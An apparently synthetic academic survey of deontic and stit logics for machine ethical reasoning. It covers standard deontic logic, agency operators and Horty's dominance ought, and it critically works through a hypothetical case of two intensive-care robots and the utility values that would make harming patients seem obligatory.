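# Deontic and Agency Logics for Machine Ethical Reasoning

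## Ethical status, possible worlds and the need for a logic of action

Deontic logic studies what follows from claims about obligation, permission and prohibition. For example, if a nurse must record every dose, then she may record this one and is forbidden to leave it out. Islamic writers had noticed by the tenth century that duty behaves rather like necessity, and European writers had done so before the fourteenth. Leibniz later set out the scheme of definitions that logicians still use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) dates the symbolic discipline mainly from 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled a logic of obligation on the modal logic of his day.

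The standard system that grew out of his work has no agents or actions, which logics of agency add. The best-known family of these is stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", in which [i]A means that agent i sees to it that A. *Agency and deontic logic* (Horty, 2001) combined stit logic with a theory of obligation. Computer scientists adopted the combination because they wanted a way to check robots' conduct against a written ethical code.

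Ethical theories assign an ethical status to outcomes (one is better than another) and to actions (one is obligatory, another forbidden). Representing a status formally means giving it a symbol and stating exactly when a sentence containing that symbol is true. Anyone can then test whether a verdict follows from given premises, and a critic who disagrees with the verdict has to identify which premise or truth condition is wrong.

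### Standard deontic logic

A possible world, or simply a world, is one complete way things could go. At each world every statement is either true or false. Standard deontic logic adds an accessibility relation to a set of worlds. It links each world w to the worlds that are ideal by the standards of w, meaning the worlds where everything obligatory at w holds. The relation has to start from some particular w because duties differ from world to world. Where Ann has borrowed a car, the ideal worlds are ones in which she brings it back; where she has borrowed nothing, they need not be. The central definition is then short:

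- OA ("it ought to be that A") is true at w when A is true in every world that is ideal from w.

Permission and prohibition can be defined using obligation and negation. A is permitted when its negation is not obligatory (PA is short for ¬O¬A), which means that A holds in at least one ideal world. A is forbidden when its negation is obligatory (FA is short for O¬A), which means that A holds in no ideal world.

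On top of ordinary propositional logic, the system has two axioms and a rule:

- O(A → B) → (OA → OB): if a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, so is its "then" part.
- OA → ¬O¬A: nothing is obligatory together with its own negation.
- If A is a theorem, then OA is a theorem.

The rule has the odd result that every logical truth is obligatory, but few logicians defend it as more than a technical convenience. The ban on conflicting obligations is a more serious commitment. It follows from seriality, the requirement that every world have at least one world that is ideal from it. If A and ¬A were both obligatory at w, both would be true in some ideal world, which is impossible. Someone who believes in real moral dilemmas could drop seriality, and the axiom with it. But then everything would be obligatory at a world with no ideal worlds, because "true in every ideal world" holds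 trivially of any statement there.

Whatever is necessary is true, but this principle fails for obligation because people break their obligations. In the model, this means that a world need not be ideal by its own standards.

None of this settles which worlds are ideal, but an ethical theory can do so by ranking worlds from worse to better. Utilitarianism holds that an action is right when it produces at least as much total well-being as any alternative. Deontology holds that an action is right when it conforms to certain duties or rules, so some acts are wrong even when their results are good. A utilitarian might therefore rank worlds by total well-being, and a deontologist by how seriously people violate their duties in them. If the ranking compares every pair of worlds, is transitive, and has at least one world at the top, the modeller can treat the top worlds as ideal. OA then means that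 A holds in all the best worlds, and the theorems stay the same.

Standard deontic logic is not quite neutral between ethical theories, so the differences between them cannot all be put into the ranking. In this logic, O(A ∧ B) implies OA, meaning that whoever ought to do two things together ought to do each. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, discusses a case of Michael Zimmerman's that challenges this principle. A man is invited to his former girlfriend's wedding. The best thing would be to go and behave well, the worst would be to go and behave badly, and declining lies in between. He could behave well if he went, but in fact he would not. "Possibilists" judge an act by the best course open to the agent that includes it, and conclude that he ought to accept. "Actualists" judge it by what would actually happen, and deny that he ought to accept. A common consequentialist rule says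 that one ought to do a thing when the result of doing it is better than the result of not doing it. By that rule, the man ought to accept and behave well, since nothing has a better result, but it is false that he ought to accept. A theory with this rule therefore contradicts a theorem of standard deontic logic.

Some philosophers conclude that the theorem has no place in a logic, because moral argument should decide such questions. Nair rejects the demand that logic be morally neutral. He regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality, so moral arguments can count against a logic just as logic can count against a moral theory. Either view has much the same practical consequence for someone building a formal model of an ethical theory. Their choice of logic already carries some ethical content, so they need to check the logic as well as the ranking against the theory.

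### The statuses of an action, and the one that does not fit

Suppose you have promised to return a friend's car by noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to show how many ethical statuses people distinguish in ordinary moral talk.

| Status | Definition | Where A holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | OA | in every ideal world | returning the car by noon |
| Forbidden | O¬A | in no ideal world | keeping it past noon |
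| Permitted | ¬O¬A | in at least one ideal world | returning it an hour early |
| Optional | ¬OA ∧ ¬O¬A | in some ideal worlds but not all | returning it with a full battery |
| Supererogatory | none available | – | buying the friend dinner as well |

Everything is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. Whatever is obligatory or optional is also permitted.

A supererogatory act is permitted but not required, and it is better than the minimum that duty allows. The standard system can express that an act is permitted and not required, but not that it is better, because it only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal. For example, suppose you have promised to return a car on time. In world L you return it late, in R you return it on time and go home, and in D you return it on time and buy dinner. L is non-ideal because you break your promise. If only D is ideal, buying dinner is obligatory,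 and if only R is ideal, buying dinner is forbidden. If both are ideal, buying dinner is optional, but only in the sense that the colour of your shirt is optional. No division of these worlds into ideal and non-ideal can represent buying dinner as both optional and admirable.

Replacing the line with a ranking is not enough. If D ranks above R and duty is still whatever holds in the best worlds, dinner is obligatory again. The logic needs both a ranking and a separate mark on it showing the least that is acceptable. Paul McNamara, partly with Edwin Mares, built logics of this kind in the 1990s. Their extra vocabulary expands the three categories of obligatory, optional and forbidden to twelve, and McNamara's later additions for praise and blame raise the count to eighty-four.

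The same gap appears in ordinary English. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice. But if "can" expresses permission and "ought" is read as O, the sentence implies that attending both is and is not obligatory. Nair points out that "must" and "have to" are the natural words for obligation, while "ought" and "should" usually indicate what is best in some way. Deontic logicians still use "ought" for obligation, which causes few problems except in discussions of supererogation.

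### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

The ethical status of an action is distinct from that of the world it leads to. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has acted wrongly, even though no one is hurt. An agent's action only rules out some worlds, and other people and chance determine which of the remaining ones comes about. Even a complete ranking of worlds therefore doesn't settle what agents should choose once they know how good the worlds are, which *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues) takes to be the main question of ethical theories.

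A farmer's crops will die unless it rains tonight. Every world with rain is better than every world without it, so "it ought to be that it rains tonight" is true by the definition above. But nobody can make it rain, so it is false that the farmer, or anyone else, ought to see to it that it rains.

Whether the maxim "ought implies can" separates these claims depends on what "can" means. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed a variant of the standard system that defines OA as "necessarily, if every normative demand is satisfied, then A". If we also assume that it is possible to satisfy every demand, it follows that whatever is obligatory is possible. Rain is possible in this sense, but the claim about the farmer requires a stronger sense of "can", in which the farmer has an action available that would guarantee rain. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026) note that "ought implies can"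 is central to the versions of stit logic that deal with obligation, and they formalize ten readings of it.

An old proposal for getting from one kind of ought to the other goes by the names of Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. It says that what an agent ought to do is simply what it ought to be that the agent does. In symbols, "i ought to see to it that A" becomes O[i]A. This handles the farmer correctly, because in no world, ideal or otherwise, does the farmer see to it that it rains. It also allows distinctions that a bare O cannot draw. Let A be "the candle is lit" and let j be Jane:

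- O[j]A: Jane ought to light the candle.
- O¬[j]A: Jane ought not to light it, though someone else may.
- O[j]¬A: Jane ought to see to it that the candle stays unlit, perhaps by locking it in a box.
- ¬O[j]A: Jane has no duty to light it.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a natural-language-processing paper, says that a key limitation of deontic logic is its difficulty in distinguishing personal obligations ("You must submit the report") from impersonal ones ("Taxes must be paid"). This criticism is fair for the standard system, but much less fair for logics with an agency operator, which represent the two obligations with different formulas.

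Horty argues that the Meinong–Chisholm formula does not give the right truth conditions. His best-known counterexample is a gamble whose best possible result is a win, although nothing clearly favours placing the bet. He therefore defines "the agent ought to see to it that A" separately, by comparing the agent's choices. Other writers doubt that all personal duties are duties to act. Jane may have an obligation to be at home at noon, for example. McNamara considers this kind of duty more basic and derives duties to act from it.

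### Why build rules into machines from the top down

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) surveys 48 systems and describes machine ethics as the study of how to design machines that act ethically on their own. A top-down approach programs the machine to apply an ethical theory or code. A bottom-up approach has the machine learn from examples or from human behaviour, and hybrid approaches combine the two. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) trace the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" to papers that Colin Allen co-wrote from 2000 onwards. Formal logic is mostly a top-down approach. It produces what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent, a machine whose moral premises an inspector can find written in its program or reasoning.

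*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) makes the boldest case for working this way. It proposes that a robot should act only when it has a proof that the action is permissible under a code humans have selected, and should do whatever the code makes obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts. It leaves the choice of code open, so a hospital could use utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and deontological ones for mercy killing. Part of the argument is that ethicists already state theories and dilemmas as sentences and reason from them, and that logic has a strong record in computer science.

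Their argument from trust is stronger. Testing a robot on many cases and finding no fault does not rule out a fault in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. Overseers can also read the proof, translated into ordinary English, and see why the robot did what it did. The guarantee holds only if the ethical code is right and the robot's description of the situation is true, and the proof establishes neither. Bringsjord and colleagues concede part of this: where people cannot formulate a code at all, they call their approach impotent and advise against deploying robots in matters of life and death. They also argued in 2006 that formalization was unavoidable because machines could not work directly with natural language. Language models now accept rules in plain English, so that reason no longer holds. But accepting a rule does not prove that a model will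 obey it, so the argument from trust still stands.

A paradox that Chisholm published in 1963 is harder to dismiss because it arises inside the logic. Bringsjord and colleagues restate it with a hospital example. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones does not perform it. The story is consistent, and similar cases probably occur in most hospitals. Write s for the operation and t for the telling, and the natural translation is Os, O(s → t), ¬s → O¬t, and ¬s. By the first axiom, Os and O(s → t) imply Ot. The other two premises imply O¬t. Together these violate the ban on conflicting obligations, so an everyday situation is impossible in the standard system. Other translations avoid the contradiction, but they make one of the four sentences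 follow from another, which is also wrong. The system therefore cannot describe situations in which someone has already failed in a duty, which a robot that works alongside people will constantly meet.

Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complain in their preface to the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that the machine ethics literature seems to have overlooked such paradoxes and conflicts of norms. This may be true of the field as a whole, although Bringsjord's group had listed Chisholm's puzzle among its own unsolved problems seventeen years earlier.

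Work on explicit rules continues. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives duties from how desirable and likely the outcomes of actions are. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) keeps the traditional links between obligatory, permissible and impermissible but applies them to doing something for a particular purpose because, it argues, a moral machine should also act for the right reasons.

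### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues devised a case that can be used to compare these systems. Two robots work overnight in an intensive-care unit, each looking after one patient recovering from trauma. Robot i cares for patient H1, who is on life support, and the staff expect to wean her off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot j cares for patient H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly medicine controls.

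Each robot can do harm for a wider benefit. Robot i can end H1's life support without human authorization. That would kill her and free her organs for five people on waiting lists who will otherwise die fairly soon. The robots know about these people from the hospital's databases. Robot j can delay H2's medicine, which would save money for a hospital that is short of it. The case is deliberately uncomfortable, since a simple utilitarian count of lives favours ending the support, while a deontological rule against killing forbids it.

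Baniasadi and colleagues modelled the story with four worlds. Here p stands for "robot i ends H1's life support" and q for "robot j delays H2's medicine".

| World | Robot i | Robot j | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | ends H1's life support | gives H2 the medicine on time | p |
| w2 | keeps the life support on | gives H2 the medicine on time | neither |
| w3 | ends H1's life support | delays H2's medicine | p and q |
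| w4 | keeps the life support on | delays H2's medicine | q |

Suppose the hospital's code makes w2 the only ideal world. Standard deontic logic then yields O¬p (it ought to be that H1's support stays on) and O¬q (it ought to be that H2 gets the medicine on time). Both look right, but neither assigns a duty to a robot, and neither robot can ensure w2 alone. If robot i keeps the support on, the result is w2 or w4, depending on robot j.

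## How stit logic represents an agent's choices

Each robot has only partial control over the outcome. Stit logic represents this by treating an agent's action as the set of worlds that remain possible once the agent has acted. The agent sees to whatever is true in all of them.

### Moments, histories and choices

The full theory starts with a tree of moments, ordered from earlier to later. The tree can branch towards the future but never towards the past, so each moment has one past and may have many possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree, including the part that still lies ahead.

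At dusk in the farmer's field, some of the histories passing through the moment include rain tonight and others do not. "It will rain tonight" is true on the histories with rain and false on the rest, so it has a truth value only relative to both a moment and a history. Logicians call such a pair an index and use it as a possible world, so a moment has as many worlds as there are histories passing through it.

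An agent's choices at a moment divide the moment's worlds into sets that do not overlap and leave no world out. Bentzen (2009) points out in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* that, as a result, no choice is empty and every world is a possible outcome of some choice of each agent. In this technical sense, even a sleeping patient has a choice, but only one, and it contains every world of the moment.

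The tree also limits which choices an agent has at a given moment. If two histories divide only at 3 a.m., a robot cannot choose between them at midnight. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) includes this principle, known as "no choice between undivided histories", among the conditions on its models.

The condition with the largest consequences is the independence of agents, which requires that any combination of choices, one from each agent, have at least one world in common. No agent can therefore make another agent's choice unavailable at the same moment. If two nurses want the last vial of a drug, a model cannot give each of them the choice "take the vial", because in no world do both take it. The modeller has to describe their choices as reaching for the vial and leave open who gets it. If one nurse moves first, the other chooses at a later moment and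 may have fewer options.

Bentzen calls the condition rather strong, though he notes that mainstream game theory assumes it too. It implies that if one agent had a choice containing a single world, and so could fix every detail of the future, every choice of any other agent would have to include that world. Since an agent's choices do not overlap, the others would have only one choice each.

Game theorists usually also assume that everyone's choices together determine a single outcome. Horty's stit logic does not require this, and neither does the version in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), so several worlds may still be possible after everyone has chosen, and which one is actual may depend on chance.

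### What an agent sees to

The main operators have these truth conditions at a world w:

- □A ("it is settled that A") is true when A holds in every world of the moment.
- [i]A ("i sees to it that A") is true when A holds in every world of the choice that i makes at w.
- [i dstit]A ("i deliberatively sees to it that A") is true when [i]A is true and □A is false.

The formula ◇A, short for ¬□¬A, is true when A holds in at least one world of the moment. So ◇[i]A means that i is able to see to it that A.

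The plain [i] is called the Chellas operator, after the logician Brian Chellas. Its drawback is that every agent counts as seeing to whatever is settled, including the truths of arithmetic and the presence of air in the room. *The deliberative stit* (1995), by John Horty and Nuel Belnap, studies the deliberative stit operator, which excludes these cases by requiring that A could have been false. Despite its name, the operator doesn't require the agent to have deliberated.

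Bentzen takes an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen that shows how the extra clause affects responsibility. A man is stuck on a horse he cannot stop. He can turn it left or right, but either way it will carry him to Rome. He turns left. By the Chellas operator, he sees to it that he ends up in Rome, because he ends up there in every world of his choice. But he does not deliberatively see to it, because he also ends up there in every world of the other choice. He does deliberatively see to it that he goes left. This matches the ordinary judgement that he is responsible for the route but not the destination.

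Deliberative stit still does not cover every case of responsibility. In another of Bentzen's cases, a random device may fire a gun at Peter unless Jones pulls the plug. Jones leaves the plug in, the gun fires and Peter dies. Jones did not see to the death in either sense, because his choice also allowed a world in which Peter survives. Yet Jones could have guaranteed that Peter lived, and most people would blame him for not doing so. Bentzen therefore defines a separate "negative" responsibility for outcomes that an agent could have prevented.

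*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) defines each operator in terms of the other and □. [i dstit]A is equivalent to [i]A ∧ ¬□A, and [i]A is equivalent to [i dstit]A ∨ □A. The Chellas operator is usually more convenient to start from because it obeys S5, a simple and well-understood modal logic. The deliberative operator is less regular, since deliberatively seeing to two things together does not imply deliberatively seeing to each. For example, the rider deliberatively sees to it that he goes left and ends up in Rome, but he does not deliberatively see to it that he ends up in Rome.

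### The relational version and the intensive-care case

Relational stit models replace the tree with a set of worlds. Equivalence relations divide the worlds into groups that don't overlap, as "was born in the same year as" divides people. One relation groups the worlds into moments, and each agent has another that groups the worlds of a moment into that agent's choices. Independence remains as a condition on how different agents' groups overlap, and the truth conditions stay the same.

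*Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* reports that ordinary possible-worlds models can simulate stit logic for formulas that do not mention time. Van Berkel and Lyon give relational models for a language that also has operators for past and future.

The relational version suits computation because a small model can be written as a short list. Baniasadi and colleagues entered the intensive-care case into IDP, a system that stores facts and rules and draws inferences from them. They listed which worlds belong to the same choice for each robot and in which worlds p and q are true. To evaluate [i]A at a world, the program finds every world in the same choice of robot i and checks whether A is true at each one. On a finite model, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the model's size. However, the programmer has to list in advance the formulas the program will evaluate.

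The four worlds form a grid in which robot i chooses the row and robot j chooses the column. As before, p stands for ending the life support and q for delaying the medicine.

| | Robot j gives the medicine on time: {w1, w2} | Robot j delays the medicine: {w3, w4} |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot i ends life support: {w1, w3}** | w1: p | w3: p and q |
| **Robot i keeps life support on: {w2, w4}** | w2: neither | w4: q |

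Independence holds because no cell is empty. Each cell happens to contain exactly one world, so the two robots together determine everything the model describes. To allow for other events, such as a power cut, the modeller would add more worlds to the cells.

Suppose that w2 is the actual world, so that both patients are well looked after:

- [i]¬p is true. Robot i's choice is {w2, w4}, and the life support stays on in both. Since it ends in w1 and w3, robot i also sees to this deliberatively.
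- [i]¬q is false. H2 does get the medicine on time in w2, but w4 belongs to the same choice of robot i, and there the medicine is late. Robot i has not seen to H2's treatment, even though the treatment went well.
- ◇[i](¬p ∧ ¬q) is false. Neither of robot i's choices guarantees that both patients are looked after, because each contains a world where the medicine is late. The same formula with j in place of i is false as well, since each of robot j's choices contains a world where life support ends.

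Together, however, the robots can secure w2. A group's choice consists of the worlds common to its members' choices, and {w2, w4} and {w1, w2} share only w2. Independence guarantees that different agents' separate abilities always combine in this way. For example, ◇[i]¬p and ◇[j]¬q together imply ◇([i]¬p ∧ [j]¬q). Van Berkel and Lyon adopt the general form of this inference as an axiom.

### Actions without names

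In the grid, {w1, w3} is the choice that ends H1's life support. The model doesn't specify whether robot i would do this by pressing a switch or by cutting a cable. Stit logic identifies an action by the worlds it leaves open, so two ways of acting that leave the same worlds open count as one choice. It also has action tokens (particular doings) but no action types (kinds of doing), so it cannot mark a choice tonight and a choice tomorrow as the same kind of action. Horty concedes this in a passage that Bentzen quotes, saying that there are particular openings of particular windows but "nothing to group them together".

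This matters for ethics because moral codes mostly concern types of action, such as killing, lying or recording a dose. A modeller can often use a statement about the result instead, as with p here, but some cases need more. In Donald Davidson's example, a man turns on a light and thereby alerts a prowler. If the light is on in exactly the worlds where the prowler is alert, the man sees to both or to neither. A description in terms of results alone therefore cannot distinguish what he did from its side effect.

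Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, responded by adding types to the models, mainly to define what an agent can do knowingly. Actions of the same type may have different results at different moments. For example, typing 4172 opens a door today, but not after someone changes the code. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) sets out Horty and Pacuit's truth condition, under which an agent knowingly sees to it that A when the type of action the agent performs guarantees A at every moment the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. Someone who types 4172 as a guess may open the door, but does not do so knowingly.

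Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, object that this semantics has major technical drawbacks. Action types are unnecessary for their original purpose, since logicians can convert any of these models into one without types that preserves what agents knowingly do. But that result concerns knowledge, and a hospital rule against a particular procedure still needs some way to identify the procedure.

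Other logics include the action in the formula. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) describes a system by Ming Xu in which [i, d]A means that agent i brings about A by doing d. Such an operator distinguishes ending life support by pressing the switch from ending it by cutting the cable.

Bentzen's reply is aimed at obligation. He treats each choice in a stit model as an action token, which may belong to several types at once, and he singles out some tokens as good. In a stit model these are the optimal choices under a ranking. Three definitions follow:

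- An agent *must* do t when every good token is of type t.
- An agent *may* do t when some good token is of type t.
- An agent *can* do t when some available token is of type t.

Suppose an agent can kill someone, eat a pear, do both or do neither, and only the two choices without killing are good. She must not kill, although she can. She may eat the pear or leave it.

These definitions also help with a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941. In standard deontic logic, "you must send the letter" implies "you must send the letter or burn it". Horty's logic has a similar theorem. The conclusion sounds wrong because people normally hear "send it or burn it" as a choice, and nobody has permitted burning. Bentzen evaluates "or" between types using pairs of good tokens, one for each alternative. Burning the letter has no good token, so the inference fails. He tested the logic against seventeen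 benchmark inferences drawn from ordinary speech, and it handled all but one correctly. The exception is the inference from "you may run and you may hide" to "you may run or hide", which holds only under an extra condition.

One drawback is that "or" now means one thing between actions and another between sentences. Bentzen also accepts that his semantics cannot handle duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, so it does not solve Chisholm's hospital puzzle.

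### Dynamic logic and the situation calculus

Dynamic logic, which computer scientists use to reason about programs, has names for actions. The formula [a]A means that A holds after every possible run of action a, and modellers can build complex actions by sequence, choice and repetition. But where several events could happen next, the basic models do not show whether an agent's choice or chance determines which one occurs. Stit logic represents what an agent controls but does not name actions, and several researchers have combined the two logics.

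Dynamic logic also has deontic versions. In Ron van der Meyden's 1996 version, a free-choice permission to do something holds only if every way of doing it is acceptable. Bentzen objects that nobody would then be permitted to eat a pear, because some ways of eating a pear involve killing someone at the same time. His own definition requires only one acceptable way. But van der Meyden's stricter definition has an advantage for a robot that acts only on proven permissions. Under Bentzen's definition, a proof that the robot may do t does not show that the particular way it is about to do t is acceptable.

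The situation calculus, another long-established formalism in artificial intelligence, describes a changing world in something close to ordinary first-order logic. Actions are named terms, such as unlock(d, t) for unlocking door d at time t. A situation is a finite sequence of actions from a starting point, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. For each fact that can change, an axiom specifies which actions make it true or false. These axioms solve the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact.

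Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, extend this method to actions that create duties, with legal contracts as the intended application. They define obligation as in standard deontic logic, but with situations in place of worlds. Earlier work by Demolombe and others ranked the alternative situations by how ideal they were. Kalala and colleagues drop the ranking and have actions change which situations are accessible.

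In the paper's running example, an agent walks to a locked door at time 20 and acquires no duty. Unlocking the door at time 30 creates a duty to get it locked again. Locking it at time 40 discharges that duty and creates another, to notify the manager, which the agent fulfils at time 50. According to a theorem in the paper, the relevant action creates the obligation, which persists until some action fulfils it. The paper also adapts regression, a procedure that turns a question about the situation after a series of actions into a question about the starting situation. Basic stit logic has no comparable account of how a particular action creates a duty.

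The theorem works better for duties to achieve something than for duties to maintain something. Under it, an obligation ends after any action that leaves the required fact true. A duty to keep H1's life support running would therefore end after the robot's next harmless action, because the life support would still be on.

The formal definition of obligation also does not include an agent, although the accompanying explanation assigns each duty to whoever performed the action. The definition could express that H2 ought to get the medicine, but not that this is robot j's duty rather than robot i's.

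## Deriving obligations from a ranking of outcomes

Deriving obligations from a grid of choices requires a ranking of its worlds and a rule for turning that ranking into duties. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, adapted such a rule from decision theory's treatment of choice under uncertainty. His 2001 book develops the rule into a theory he calls dominance act utilitarianism. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, describe the result as the most extensively studied deontic stit logic.

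### The procedure

The rule needs to know each agent's choices and the value of each history. The value is a number that stays the same over time and for every agent. Only the order of the numbers matters, so replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 20 and 300 changes no verdict. The following steps determine what agent i ought to do at a moment:

1. List every combination of choices open to the other agents. Each combination is a separate case (Horty's word is "state").
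2. Compare i's choices with one another within each case.
3. Discard any choice that another one dominates by doing at least as well in every case and better in some.
4. Whatever all the remaining choices guarantee is obligatory.

Working case by case relies on "sure-thing reasoning". If one choice is better whatever the other agents do, then it is better even for someone who doesn't know what they will do.

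Let K and K′ be choices of agent i, and let S be a case, meaning the set of worlds common to the other agents' choices. For sets of worlds X and Y, X ≤ Y means that no world in X has a higher value than any world in Y.

- K ⪯ K′ when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every case S.
- K ≺ K′ (K′ dominates K) when K ⪯ K′ holds and K′ ⪯ K does not.
- K is optimal when no available choice dominates it.
- ⊗ᵢA ("i ought to see to it that A") is true when A holds in every world of every optimal choice.

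An agent with finitely many choices always has an optimal one, but an agent with infinitely many may not. Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, gives an example in which an agent picks a natural number and the value of picking n is n. Every choice is worse than the next, so none is optimal, and the last definition would make everything obligatory because "every optimal choice" applies to nothing. The general definition avoids this:

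- ⊗ᵢA is true when, for every choice K that does not guarantee A, there is a choice K′ that dominates K and guarantees A, and every K″ with K′ ⪯ K″ also guarantees A.

A is obligatory if, for any choice that fails to guarantee A, there is a point higher in the ranking beyond which every choice guarantees it. Picking a number above 2 is therefore obligatory, but picking an even number is not, because there are always higher odd numbers. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) uses the same clause. With finitely many choices, the clause gives the same results as the simpler definition.

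The general definition still has an uncomfortable consequence in Murakami's example. For every n, the agent ought to pick a number above n. The agent can fulfil any one of these duties but cannot fulfil them all.

### The gamble and the two kinds of ought

Suppose you can bet $5 on a coin toss or keep it, and only the money matters. You end up with $10 if you bet and win, nothing if you bet and lose, and $5 if you don't bet.

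The best history is the one in which you win, and you bet in that history. Under the rule that whatever holds in all the best worlds ought to be, it ought to be that you bet. The Meinong–Chisholm formula then implies that you ought to bet. You would have the same duty if your chance of winning were one in a million. Paul Bartha (2002), in a review of Horty's book, calls it doubly strange that this follows regardless of the probabilities.

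Suppose betting may lead to 10 or 0, while keeping the money leads to 5. Under Horty's procedure, both choices are optimal because neither dominates the other. You have a duty to do something only if every optimal choice guarantees it, so you have no duty to bet or to keep the money.

It can also be true that an agent ought to do something but false that it ought to be that she does it. Suppose a nurse can lock a drug cabinet or leave it open, and a thief may or may not visit. The outcome in which the cabinet is open and the thief comes is worse than the other three, which are equally good. Locking the cabinet dominates leaving it open, so the nurse ought to lock it. But in one of the best outcomes the cabinet is open and no thief comes, so it is false that it ought to be that she locks it.

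Bartha objects that the gamble treats your winnings as the only value. If the bookmaker's losses count equally, all the outcomes are equally good and the example fails. He suggests replacing it with a decision on whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster.

McNamara, who also reviewed the book, raises a deeper objection. The argument assumes that if something ought to be, whatever it necessitates ought to be too. In the example, it ought to be that you win, and you cannot win without betting, so it ought to be that you bet. Many philosophers reject this principle because of the paradoxes of deontic logic, and they could keep the Meinong–Chisholm formula without accepting a duty to gamble. The example therefore refutes the formula only if we also accept the standard account of "ought to be", under which the principle always holds.

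A modeller also has to decide whether to treat the coin as an agent. Suppose one bet pays $10 on heads, another pays $9 on heads, and both pay nothing on tails. If the modeller treats the coin as chance, there is only one case, and the $10 bet does not dominate because it could pay $0, which is less than the $9 the other bet might pay. If the modeller adds the coin as an agent that "chooses" heads or tails, there are two cases and the $10 bet dominates. McNamara notes that, by Horty's definition, a choice is not even as good as itself if its outcomes within some case differ in value.

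### A duty to end life support

Baniasadi and colleagues assign utilities to the four worlds of the intensive-care case.

| | Robot j gives the medicine on time | Robot j delays the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot i ends life support** | w1: 0.5 | w3: 1.5 |
| **Robot i keeps life support on** | w2: 0 | w4: 1 |

If robot j gives the medicine on time, ending life support yields 0.5 and keeping it on yields 0. If robot j delays the medicine, ending life support yields 1.5 and keeping it on yields 1. Ending life support dominates, so robot i ought to end H1's life support, and ⊗ᵢp is true. Delaying the medicine also yields more than giving it on time, both if life support ends (1.5 rather than 0.5) and if it stays on (1 rather than 0), so robot j ought to delay H2's medicine, and ⊗ⱼq is true.

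Robot i's duty to end life support follows only if the choices are compared case by case. Baniasadi and colleagues' definition of "optimal" compares every outcome of one choice with every outcome of the other. Ending life support can yield as little as 0.5 and keeping it on can yield as much as 1, so by that definition neither is better and robot i has no duty either way. Yet Baniasadi and colleagues say that the utilitarian ranking favours ending life support, which requires Horty's case-by-case comparison. Robot j's duty follows under both definitions, since both outcomes of delaying are better than both outcomes of giving the medicine on time.

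The numbers are hard to defend. Baniasadi and colleagues follow the economist John Harsanyi and calculate a group utility for each world by averaging one number per robot. Robot i contributes 1 if it ends life support, robot j contributes 2 if it delays the medicine, and each contributes 0 otherwise. H1's death and H2's pain subtract nothing, and the money saved on medicine counts for twice as much as organs for five people. They say they are not assessing whether the utilities are right.

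A utilitarian can reach the opposite verdict without changing the logic. If H1's death lowers the value of w1 and w3 by 2, they drop to −1.5 and −0.5. Keeping life support on is then better whatever robot j does, so robot i ought to keep it on. Even a small change in the values can alter the verdict. The program listing in the same paper uses different individual utilities, which average to 0 for w1 and 0.5 for w2, the reverse of their earlier values. Keeping life support on is then better if the medicine comes on time, and ending it is better if the medicine is late, so robot i has no duty either way.

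The logic ensures only that the duties follow from the values and the choices. Replacing the dominance ought with the Meinong–Chisholm formula would not protect the patients either, since w3 is the best world under the original values and both robots cause harm in it. The logic also has no separate component for a ban on killing, so a modeller who wants one has to build it into the ranking, as Baniasadi and colleagues do by adding a deontological ordering.

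### The logic of the dominance ought

Murakami (2004), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic*, found a sound and complete set of axioms for Horty's operator, meaning that they prove exactly the formulas that are true in every model of this kind. The system includes the usual S5 axioms for □ and [i], the independence of agents, and principles about obligation, which van Berkel and Lyon list as follows:

- ⊗ᵢ(A → B) → (⊗ᵢA → ⊗ᵢB). This is the counterpart of the first axiom of standard deontic logic.
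- □A → ([i]A ∧ ⊗ᵢA). Agents see to, and ought to see to, whatever is settled.
- ⊗ᵢA → ◇[i]A. If an agent ought to see to something, some available choice guarantees it.
- ◇⊗ᵢA → □⊗ᵢA. An agent's duties are the same in every world of the moment, so they do not depend on what the agent goes on to choose.
- □([i]A → [i]B) → (⊗ᵢA → ⊗ᵢB). If every choice that guarantees A also guarantees B, a duty to see to A brings with it a duty to see to B.

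The second axiom makes it a duty to see to it that 2 + 2 = 4. Van Berkel and Lyon also define a deliberative ought, which excludes such duties in the same way as the deliberative stit operator does.

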